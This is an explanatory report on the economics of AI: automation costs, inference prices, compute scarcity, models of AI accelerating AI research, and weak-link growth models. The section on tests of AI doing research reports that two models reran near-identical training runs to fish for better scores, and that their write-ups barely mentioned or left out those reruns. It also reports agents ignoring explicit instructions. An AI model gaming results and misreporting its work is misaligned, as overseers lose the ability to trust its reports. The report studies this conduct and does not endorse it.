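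Complex tasks are still harder to automate when companies share systems. With one system per industry group, AI could take over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation. It could take over about 6% of zoologists' time, all through partial automation, because their tasks involve some 250 categories. Even the economy-wide system would replace work that accounts for less than 4% of all US pay, since most work is not visual.

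The study assumes that workers pick up where the model stopped and never review what it has already decided, but the $30 example is most sensitive to that review. Including review would make partial automation less attractive, and would probably push companies towards automating a task fully or not at all.

### What a model run costs now

The price of inference is falling fast, though how fast depends on the performance level held fixed. For a given benchmark score, *The Price of Progress* found that the cost fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31× a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7× for the lowest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* cites the same 5× to 10× range but warns that benchmarks may overstate the trend, because distilled models do unusually well on them and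 seem more brittle elsewhere.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks prices per token until October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. After adjustment for capability, speed and other features, prices fell by 71% a year, or a factor of about 3.4. This is a slower decline than in the benchmark figures, which also account for how many tokens each model uses and include only the cheapest models at each performance level.

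The average price buyers actually paid fell by just 17% a year. Buyers took most of the gain as better models, as expected from the $14 calculation. They also bought far more, with weekly use on the marketplace growing from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, so a company that keeps using an old model gets almost none of the price decline.

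The cost of running a model of fixed size falls more slowly still. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, a fall of about 37% a year or a little more. It does not expect providers to pass all of the savings on to business customers.

Meanwhile, each task uses more compute. Gartner estimates that agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on a set of abstract puzzles. At that price, the attempt is by far the largest cost in the example.

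An AI attempt at ordinary technical work still costs much less than paying a person to do it. Epoch AI put an hour's worth of debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for an engineer. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, quotes an earlier measurement in which eight-hour agent runs cost about $123 each and human experts about $1,855. At those prices, using the agent would cost no more than hiring the expert even if only one run in fifteen succeeded, provided that identifying the successful run cost nothing.

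Checking AI's work takes time, and there is little evidence on how much. According to OpenAI figures relayed by the investor Tunguz, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over a six-month period still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Intervention is therefore becoming rarer in at least one company, though that company knows its own models unusually well. Neither figure measures the minutes people spend on checking, which are needed to apply the assignment rule.

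Companies may be able to check less without accepting more errors. Li and colleagues cite work by Nikhil Agarwal and others on dividing cases between people and predictive systems, in which the best policy is to let the system decide the cases where it is confident and send the uncertain ones to people. If a company could safely skip the check on half of the attempts in the $30 example, it would save 17%, the same as if it halved the checking time. This works only if the model's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy.

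### What happens when compute is scarce

A single company can usually buy as much inference as it wants at the posted price, but total supply is limited because chips and data centres take time to build. In Esposito and Zhang's model, suppliers provide more compute only at a higher price. An efficiency gain first raises the cutoff, making the machine cheaper than a worker for more tasks. If those tasks need more compute than the gain frees up on the old ones, the price of compute rises and the cutoff falls part of the way back. If efficiency rises by 50% and the price of compute by 20%, with wages unchanged, the cutoff rises by only 25%.

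A shortage of chips would hold back compute-heavy tasks, such as long agent tasks, well before it affected short questions and answers. In the $30 example, the price of an attempt could rise sixteenfold, from $2 to $32, before the person became the cheaper choice. If an attempt instead cost $28 because an agent worked on it for hours, and checking and redoing still cost $28, a rise of about 15% in the price of an attempt would make the person cheaper.

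Esposito and Zhang simulate a 50% gain in compute efficiency together with a 25% fall in part of the effort of starting a new product. If a 1% higher price increases the supply of compute by 4%, consumption is 8.0% higher after 15 years. If it increases supply by only 0.25%, consumption is 5.7% higher, so inflexible supply removes more than a quarter of the gain. Many of the inputs, including review times and the compute each task needs, were chosen rather than measured, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

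Posted prices show little sign of scarcity so far. Weighted by use, prices for models already on the marketplace Zhang and colleagues studied rose by about 11% a year, but this was because low launch prices ended for two popular models. A shortage can also take the form of queues and usage limits, which a price index doesn't measure.

In the same model, savings on a task are distinct from losses of paid work. If companies can sell more as soon as their costs fall, the efficiency gain reduces total paid hours by only 0.07% at first. If existing products take years to find more customers, hours fall by 4.6% at once after a sudden gain and take about three years to recover. If the gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by at most 0.23%. US data up to early 2026 show no link between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that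 this fits the slow version of their model and the possibility that AI has had no effect on payrolls equally well.

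## When AI does part of the research that improves AI

Until recently, human researchers made nearly all the improvements in AI algorithms. If AI models do part of this work, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it keeps getting faster. It could turn one developer's temporary lead into a lasting one. How far the loop can go depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and whether more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

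### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress in algorithms with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, which is the same thing as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. K is research compute and L is research labour. F is a CES function that combines the two into research effort, and θ is a scaling constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

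growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ

The exponent φ (phi) describes whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is 1, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage improvement from a given effort by 29%. If φ is above 1, past discoveries make the next ones easier.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes the loss from working in parallel. Doubling effort doubles progress if λ = 1, but increases it by only 62% if λ = 0.7, because some teams duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

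Economists can infer something about the two exponents from history. For A to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires

λ / (1−φ) = growth rate of A / growth rate of F

Suppose research effort doubles every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the ratio of efficiency's growth rate to research effort's is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If efficiency improves only 1.6-fold, the ratio is about 0.7. Published estimates of efficiency growth include both the tripling and the 1.6-fold improvement. When AI can easily replace research compute, a ratio of 1 is the threshold for an explosion.

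### Letting AI supply the labour

Whitfill and Wu next suppose that an AI can do everything a human researcher does. Research labour then equals the number of human researchers plus the number of AI workers that the available chips can run, and the number of AI workers rises in proportion to A. They hold the quantity of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could cause an explosion. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour. In the table, γ is the weight of compute in F. The last two columns use invented values (φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5) and show what happens once AI researchers far outnumber human ones.

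| σ | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side in the example | Time for each doubling of A, against the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 | 41% longer |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.85 | 11% longer |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 | 13% shorter |

When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, as the fixed input did in the first section's example. Beyond some point, more AI researchers add almost nothing, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

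At σ = 1, extra labour always raises research effort, but with an exponent below 1, so compute still limits the gain. When σ is above 1, research effort can keep growing through labour alone, and the condition no longer depends on the weight of compute.

If every doubling takes 13% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings takes only about 7.7 times as long as the first. The formula therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, so it must stop describing the world before then. A limit on how good algorithms can get would end the process but would not necessarily make it slow. If the first doubling took three months, algorithms would reach the limit that the GATE model assumes, a 100,000-fold improvement, in about 21 months.

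Complementarity rules out a permanent acceleration (unless φ is above 1), but it can still allow a very large temporary one. If the ceilings from the first section's example are applied to research effort, with λ = 0.7, an unlimited number of AI researchers would make progress at most 62% faster at σ = 0.5, but almost 80 times as fast at σ = 0.9. These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find. Knowing whether σ is above or below 1 is therefore less useful for predicting the next few years than it seems.

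### Two estimates of σ from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ is the strength of that response. They therefore regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of the wage to the price of compute, allowing for permanent differences between companies.

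This gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes and an explosion at least possible.

Their second version addresses the objection that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. A test that was informative for GPT-2 might be of little use for a model thousands of times larger. This version therefore measures the input that researchers work with as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

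A made-up example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a laboratory responds by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in raw compute, this is a large response to the price change, and σ is 2.58. But suppose the laboratory's largest models also need 380 times as much compute. A full-sized experiment then costs 38 times as much relative to pay as before. If the laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, it is treating experiments and researchers as near-perfect complements.

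Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

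One change in how they calculated compute prices was enough to move the result from above 1 to 0.89, so their description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout is not quite right.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. The headcounts include operations and product staff. The wage data are good for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, but the rest come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Research compute is the worst-measured variable. Their only figure came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu's much lower estimate of the share that went to final training runs suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

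Assuming the wrong ratio would not harm the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments per company never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so the fact that it explains 98% of the variation is only weak evidence in its favor.

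The historical data also come from a period, 2014 to 2024, when compute became abundant relative to researchers, whereas an intelligence explosion would make researchers abundant relative to compute. A CES function has the same σ in both cases by assumption, but real laboratories might find it easy to use more chips per person and hard to use a thousand more researchers per chip.

There is some reason to prefer the second version. Adding training compute to the regression changed σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. There is also evidence that some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale and that many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, which suggests that researchers need big experiments. But AI systems doing research might become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, an ability that Whitfill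 and Wu hold constant. If that ability improved steadily, a fixed stock of chips would support a growing number of useful experiments, and compute would constrain research less than a σ near zero implies.

### Feedback through chips and the rest of the economy

Computing power would not stay fixed for long if AI could also help design chips and raise the income to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors and two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in another. For example, better software speeds up chip research, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing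 returns to ideas.

Loops that would die out separately can sustain each other. Suppose that 1% more AI research labour eventually makes software 0.8% better and chips 0.3% better. Neither effect is self-sustaining, because each returns less than the 1% that went in. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so together they return 1.1%, and the process accelerates. If companies spend part of the extra income on more chips, that adds to the total. (These numbers are invented. The model has more sectors and connections.)

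A simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fitted to trends in AI progress, assumes that AI fully automates software research and automates just 5% of the work in other sectors. It reaches a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time, within six years. So little automation elsewhere can be enough when software research is already close to sustaining its own acceleration. Full automation of software research is a stronger assumption, and the six-year estimate would mean little if the last few percent of that work proved hard to automate.

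Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software improvement alone, about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. It draws on then-unpublished mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, but the odds are judgements, not estimates from data. Their order agrees with Trammell and Korinek, who find that fully automating production would robustly raise growth, while automating research might not transform the economy by itself. The odds fall as the loops get faster, from chip production, which needs factories that take years to build, to software, which can spread to every chip in a day.

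### Work that AI cannot speed up

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of earlier sections), reduces AI's effect on any field of research to three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. His framework applies to both cancer drugs and software design, though the three quantities can differ a great deal between fields.

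A project might need eight weeks of coding and analysis and two weeks of waiting for a training run. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks instead of ten, about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did that work instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. Once AI is good at the tasks it does, making it more intelligent adds little speed unless it can also take on new tasks or shorten the wait. A higher score on a general benchmark may therefore hardly affect the speed of research, which is why Benjamin Jones wants tests of AI to be tied to particular fields and their tasks.

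Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks exist but find that they do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. In the example, if AI could also eliminate one of the two remaining weeks, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from five to ten. If it kept eliminating half of what was left, the limit would keep doubling. So the two papers need not contradict each other. They differ on how the unautomated share will change, which cannot be determined from the algebra in either paper. Better models might eliminate a week spent arguing over which result to trust, but they will not eliminate a week of arithmetic on a given chip.

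### Too many researchers at once

The research equation also assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however much effort there already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot-making factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

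Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of the raw supply of effort and the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls those methods parallelization technology. Suppose a laboratory has tools that let it use 10,000 researchers productively, and AI raises the number it can run to a million. The usual equation with λ = 0.7 gives a 25-fold speed-up from having 100 times as many researchers, but Trammell's proposal gives no speed-up, because the tools still limit useful effort to that of 10,000.

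What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the usual result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion occurs later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate forever.

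Past growth rates can then rule out an explosion but cannot show that one will happen. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research inputs grew, there would be no explosion in Trammell's model either. Faster improvement would leave the outcome open, because there have never been so many researchers that this ceiling was the main constraint.

Two features of AI research make the ceiling likely. First, each training run contains steps that need the results of earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any one run much shorter. Faster chips would help, but somebody has to develop them first. Second, a million AI researchers would have to coordinate their work. They need different plans, a way to choose among them and a way to learn from one another's results.

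AI teams have advantages over human ones because new copies can start with everything existing copies know, and copies can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when AI replaces people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Developers could train the copies to be more varied. Automation can also speed up research without adding researchers, because each AI researcher may become more intelligent.

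Nobody has measured this ceiling properly. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat work. One problem he proposes is how to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Prime Intellect, an AI company, already runs agents on a contest of this kind, which counts the training steps a model with 124 million parameters needs to reach a set level of error. The agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim on the public leaderboard is 2,600. A single clear score makes such a contest easy to run at different team sizes, but it also makes the task unlike most research, which includes choosing what to measure.

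### Tests of AI doing research by itself

The perfect AI researchers assumed in some economic models do not exist yet. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested how far away they are. They gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a better way to improve a model after its main training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO or had access to the internet.

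By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. The improvement seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them and GPT-5.6 Sol's left out its own, so people had to check every result. In the previous section's terms, the failure rate and the checking time were both high, and cheaper compute would have done little to reduce either.

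The models evidently had trouble both thinking of an idea and carrying it out well. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included SDPO. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method, without mentioning where it came from, and Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the original result even when given the text of the paper. The test covers only one invention, though, and the models might have done better on another.

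In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both attempts. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the same experiment, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings, and they ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper should be.

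Together, these studies cover only two papers and one invention, so they cannot show how often agents would succeed across AI research. The agents could write and run the code but were poor at judging whether a line of research was worth pursuing, which suggests that this judgment is the missing part of the work.

### How much AI speeds up human researchers

An AI that cannot finish a research project alone can still make the people running the project much faster. To look for this effect in Anthropic's pace of progress, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and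 October 2025.

The main evidence is an index of many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

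Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The 80% is a guess by people who saw that evidence. AI development is easiest to automate, and progress is easiest to measure, on well-specified tasks, so the pace may be different for open-ended work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's result to estimate how much AI is speeding up progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the pace at 1.7 times the historical one. The calculation is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's index. Applying the same 80% to METR's alternative analyses gives a range from about 1.1 to 2.5. The estimate adds no new measurement, so it is subject to all of METR's uncertainty.

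It still surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded. φ, λ, σ and Trammell's ceiling determine whether it compounds, and one year of faster progress is too short a record to estimate all four.

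Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times requires a much larger increase in research labour. Suppose physical compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so that algorithms normally supply about 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If physical compute keeps growing at the same pace, algorithms have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for effective compute to grow 70% faster. In the research equation with λ = 0.7, that takes 4.2 times as much research effort. Labour then has to increase more than 17-fold if σ is 1, research compute is fixed, and compute and labour have equal weights.

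This calculation is also a rough test of σ. With the same weights and fixed research compute, no amount of labour could raise research effort 4.2-fold unless σ were above about 0.67. A σ near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, would have ruled out the speed-up. But METR said it would not be surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3. That would need a 1.9-fold rise in research effort, which a σ of 0.5 would allow. Anthropic's research compute also may not have been fixed. Its spending on compute was rising steeply, and if some of that money bought more experiments, researchers and compute could still be strong complements.

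## Why the tasks that improve least limit total output

Most products need many kinds of work, and AI raises output only through the work it does, however fast it improves. To sell a smartphone, a company has to design it, obtain chips that meet exact specifications, bring the parts together on time, and ship and advertise the finished phone. Jones (2026) uses this example in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* essay, to explain weak links, which are essential tasks whose slow improvement limits total output. Even if a company could design a phone in an afternoon, it could sell only as many phones as its factories could build.

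### Machines compete within a task and help everywhere else

Economists express this with a formula that has two levels. At the lower level, either machines or people can do a given task, and each can fully replace the other:

Yᵢ = (machine productivity at task i × machines used) + (worker productivity at task i × workers used)

A firm uses whichever is cheaper. At the upper level, a CES function combines all the tasks into output:

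Y = [Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and αᵢ is the weight of task i. In weak-link models, σ is below 1. A program that reads X-rays therefore competes with the people who read them, but it makes surgeons more valuable because more patients arrive with a diagnosis.

In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, one badly done task can ruin a whole product. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model describes automation task by task, but assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals 1. Its long-run growth rate is g/(1−a), where g is the rate of general technical progress and a is the share of tasks that machines do. If g is 1%, automating half of all tasks instead of a third raises growth from 1.5% to 2% a year and the capital share from a third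 to a half.

Aghion and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the twentieth century, when automation continued while US growth and the capital share stayed roughly stable. In their model, σ is below 1, so automating more tasks raises the capital share while the falling prices of already automated goods lower it. In one of their examples, firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth is steady and the capital share settles at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly every task. William Baumol had described this price effect in 1967 as a "cost disease", in which sectors whose productivity improves slowly take up a growing share of spending.

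### What happens when some tasks become free

Suppose labour is the only input, all tasks matter equally and each has the same number of workers. Set total output at 1 initially. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/Yᵢ, where Yᵢ is the output of task i. A task available in unlimited quantity therefore adds zero to that average.

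1. AI makes half of the tasks free, and all workers stay where they are. The average of 1/Yᵢ falls from 1 to ½, so output doubles. The workers whose tasks became free now contribute nothing.
2. Those workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now has twice as many people. The average falls to ¼, so output is four times its original level.

If 90% of tasks become free, output rises to 10 when workers stay put and to 100 when they move. In general, if s is the share of tasks left to people,

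output when workers stay = s^(σ/(σ−1))

output when workers move = s^(1/(σ−1))

| σ | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Moving displaced workers into the remaining jobs multiplies output by 1/s at any value of σ. When σ is low, this accounts for most of the gain from free AI, so an economy would gain little if its displaced workers could not do those jobs.

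Most of the gain also comes when few tasks are left for workers to do. With σ = 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, making the first 5% of tasks free raises output by 11%. Going from 90% to 95% quadruples output, because the same workers then concentrate on half as many tasks.

Tasks in an economy are hard to count, so Jones and Tonetti restate the first formula in terms of spending. If tasks that account for a share c of GDP become free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. These estimates cover only the work that software already does. An AI that writes software for new purposes would automate more tasks, which would make c larger.

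Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work for free. They take this work to be half of all labour and a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, GDP rises by about 19% (they round it to 18%). With σ = 0.75, it more than triples. In both cases, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all took up the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of about 48% at σ = 0.3. That is still modest for an economy with free cognitive work, because the other tasks would have no more machines or buildings than before.

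### When the quality of each task matters

In the CES formula, output depends on how much of each task gets done. Kremer's model instead multiplies together how well people do each task, and doing more of a task cannot make up for doing it badly. If a product needs ten tasks and each succeeds 90% of the time, the product works about 35% of the time.

This changes the decision to automate, because the assignment rule in the section on finished work compares the cost of a machine and a person on only one task. Suppose the task costs $60 by hand and is part of a product that sells for $10,000. A free machine that spoils one more product in a hundred saves $60 but loses $100 per product on average, so the firm should keep the worker. If the other tasks already ruin half of the products, the extra failures cost only $50 on average, and the machine is worth using. An error-prone machine therefore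 does the most harm in firms that do everything else well.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who call this setting O-ring automation, describe an effect that works in the other direction. A worker with fewer tasks can spend more time on each and do it better. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a worker divides ten hours among ten tasks, and that each task fails 10% of the time if it gets one hour and 5% of the time if it gets two. If a machine that also fails 10% of the time takes over five tasks, the worker can spend two hours on each of the other five. The product then works 46% of the time instead of 35%, although the machine is no better than the worker was. If the machine took over all ten tasks, the success rate would fall back to 35%, but the firm would no longer need the worker.

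Estimating automation one task at a time misses both effects. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones recalls that the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists and their pay is higher, which Jones attributes to the many tasks they do besides reading scans. He expects the opposite for drivers if AI takes over their whole job.

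When tasks are complementary, a breakdown in one also lowers output more than a comparable improvement raises it, even in the CES formula. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them ten times less productive cuts output by 68% at first. The CES formula gives a loss of 68% if σ is 0.2, 39% if it is 0.3 and 8% if it is 0.5. The calculation also assumes that nobody finds a way around the failure. In Neely's real example, a new router at one radio facility in Arkansas flooded the US aviation network with data in November 2026, which led to a nationwide halt to departures. Jones concludes that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since an attacker needs to damage only one link.

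### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, apply the many-task model to US data since 1950. They published versions in January, March and November 2026. The March version sets σ between tasks at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and divides TFP growth as follows:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

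Machine improvement is how much better machines get each year at the tasks they do, and worker improvement is the same for people. The baseline is worker improvement plus all other sources of productivity, such as better products.

The formula has no separate term for switching a task from people to machines. A firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task while people hardly improve.

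To estimate the terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated, which official statistics don't record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. For private business overall, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

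If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1.7% a year, the formula for workers who move implies that concentrating labour on fewer tasks raises its productivity by 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4% a year. Labour's measured productivity, adjusted for changes in the labour share, rose by only 2.3% a year. The difference, about −0.1% a year, is the baseline, so people could have got better at their tasks only if something else made the economy less productive.

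TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the faster improvement of machines must account for slightly more than all of that growth. Dividing this contribution by a capital share of 0.35 implies that machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Yet capital's measured productivity fell by 1.0% a year because firms spread their machines over more and more tasks.

If firms automate tasks with at least average labour costs, the baseline is at most −0.1% and the machines' advantage is at least 3.6 points. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, tends to be easy for machines.

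They then estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Products from the automated tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in those machines would then have added almost nothing to growth.

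The 87% share of growth lost depends on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. A share above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, the minimum advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for nearly all growth. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. That version put the lost growth at "essentially all" of the total and the machines' advantage at 5 points or more.

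A later draft apparently uses a lower σ. Bayesian Investor, a blog that examines the paper, gives it as 0.2, which reproduces Neely's 68%. If nothing else changed, freezing automation would remove between 57% and 87% of growth. Automation would still account for most growth since 1950, but only if the ChatGPT estimates are about right. Checking those estimates against historical records would do more to settle the question than a better estimate of σ.

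### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which part of output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model at two speeds.

In the slower simulation, machines keep their historical advantage of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. This figure was 19% in the January version and is 15% in Jones's slides from May.

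In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Even in this extreme case, growth takes until 2040 to approach 10% a year, and income doesn't become infinite until shortly before 2060. In the May slides, growth in 2040 is 13%.

Both results depend on machines eventually being able to do everything. If people must always do 3% of tasks, there is no explosion, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the slower simulation, this case looks the same as full automation for about 75 years, so we couldn't use growth figures from the next few decades to tell which of the two is coming.

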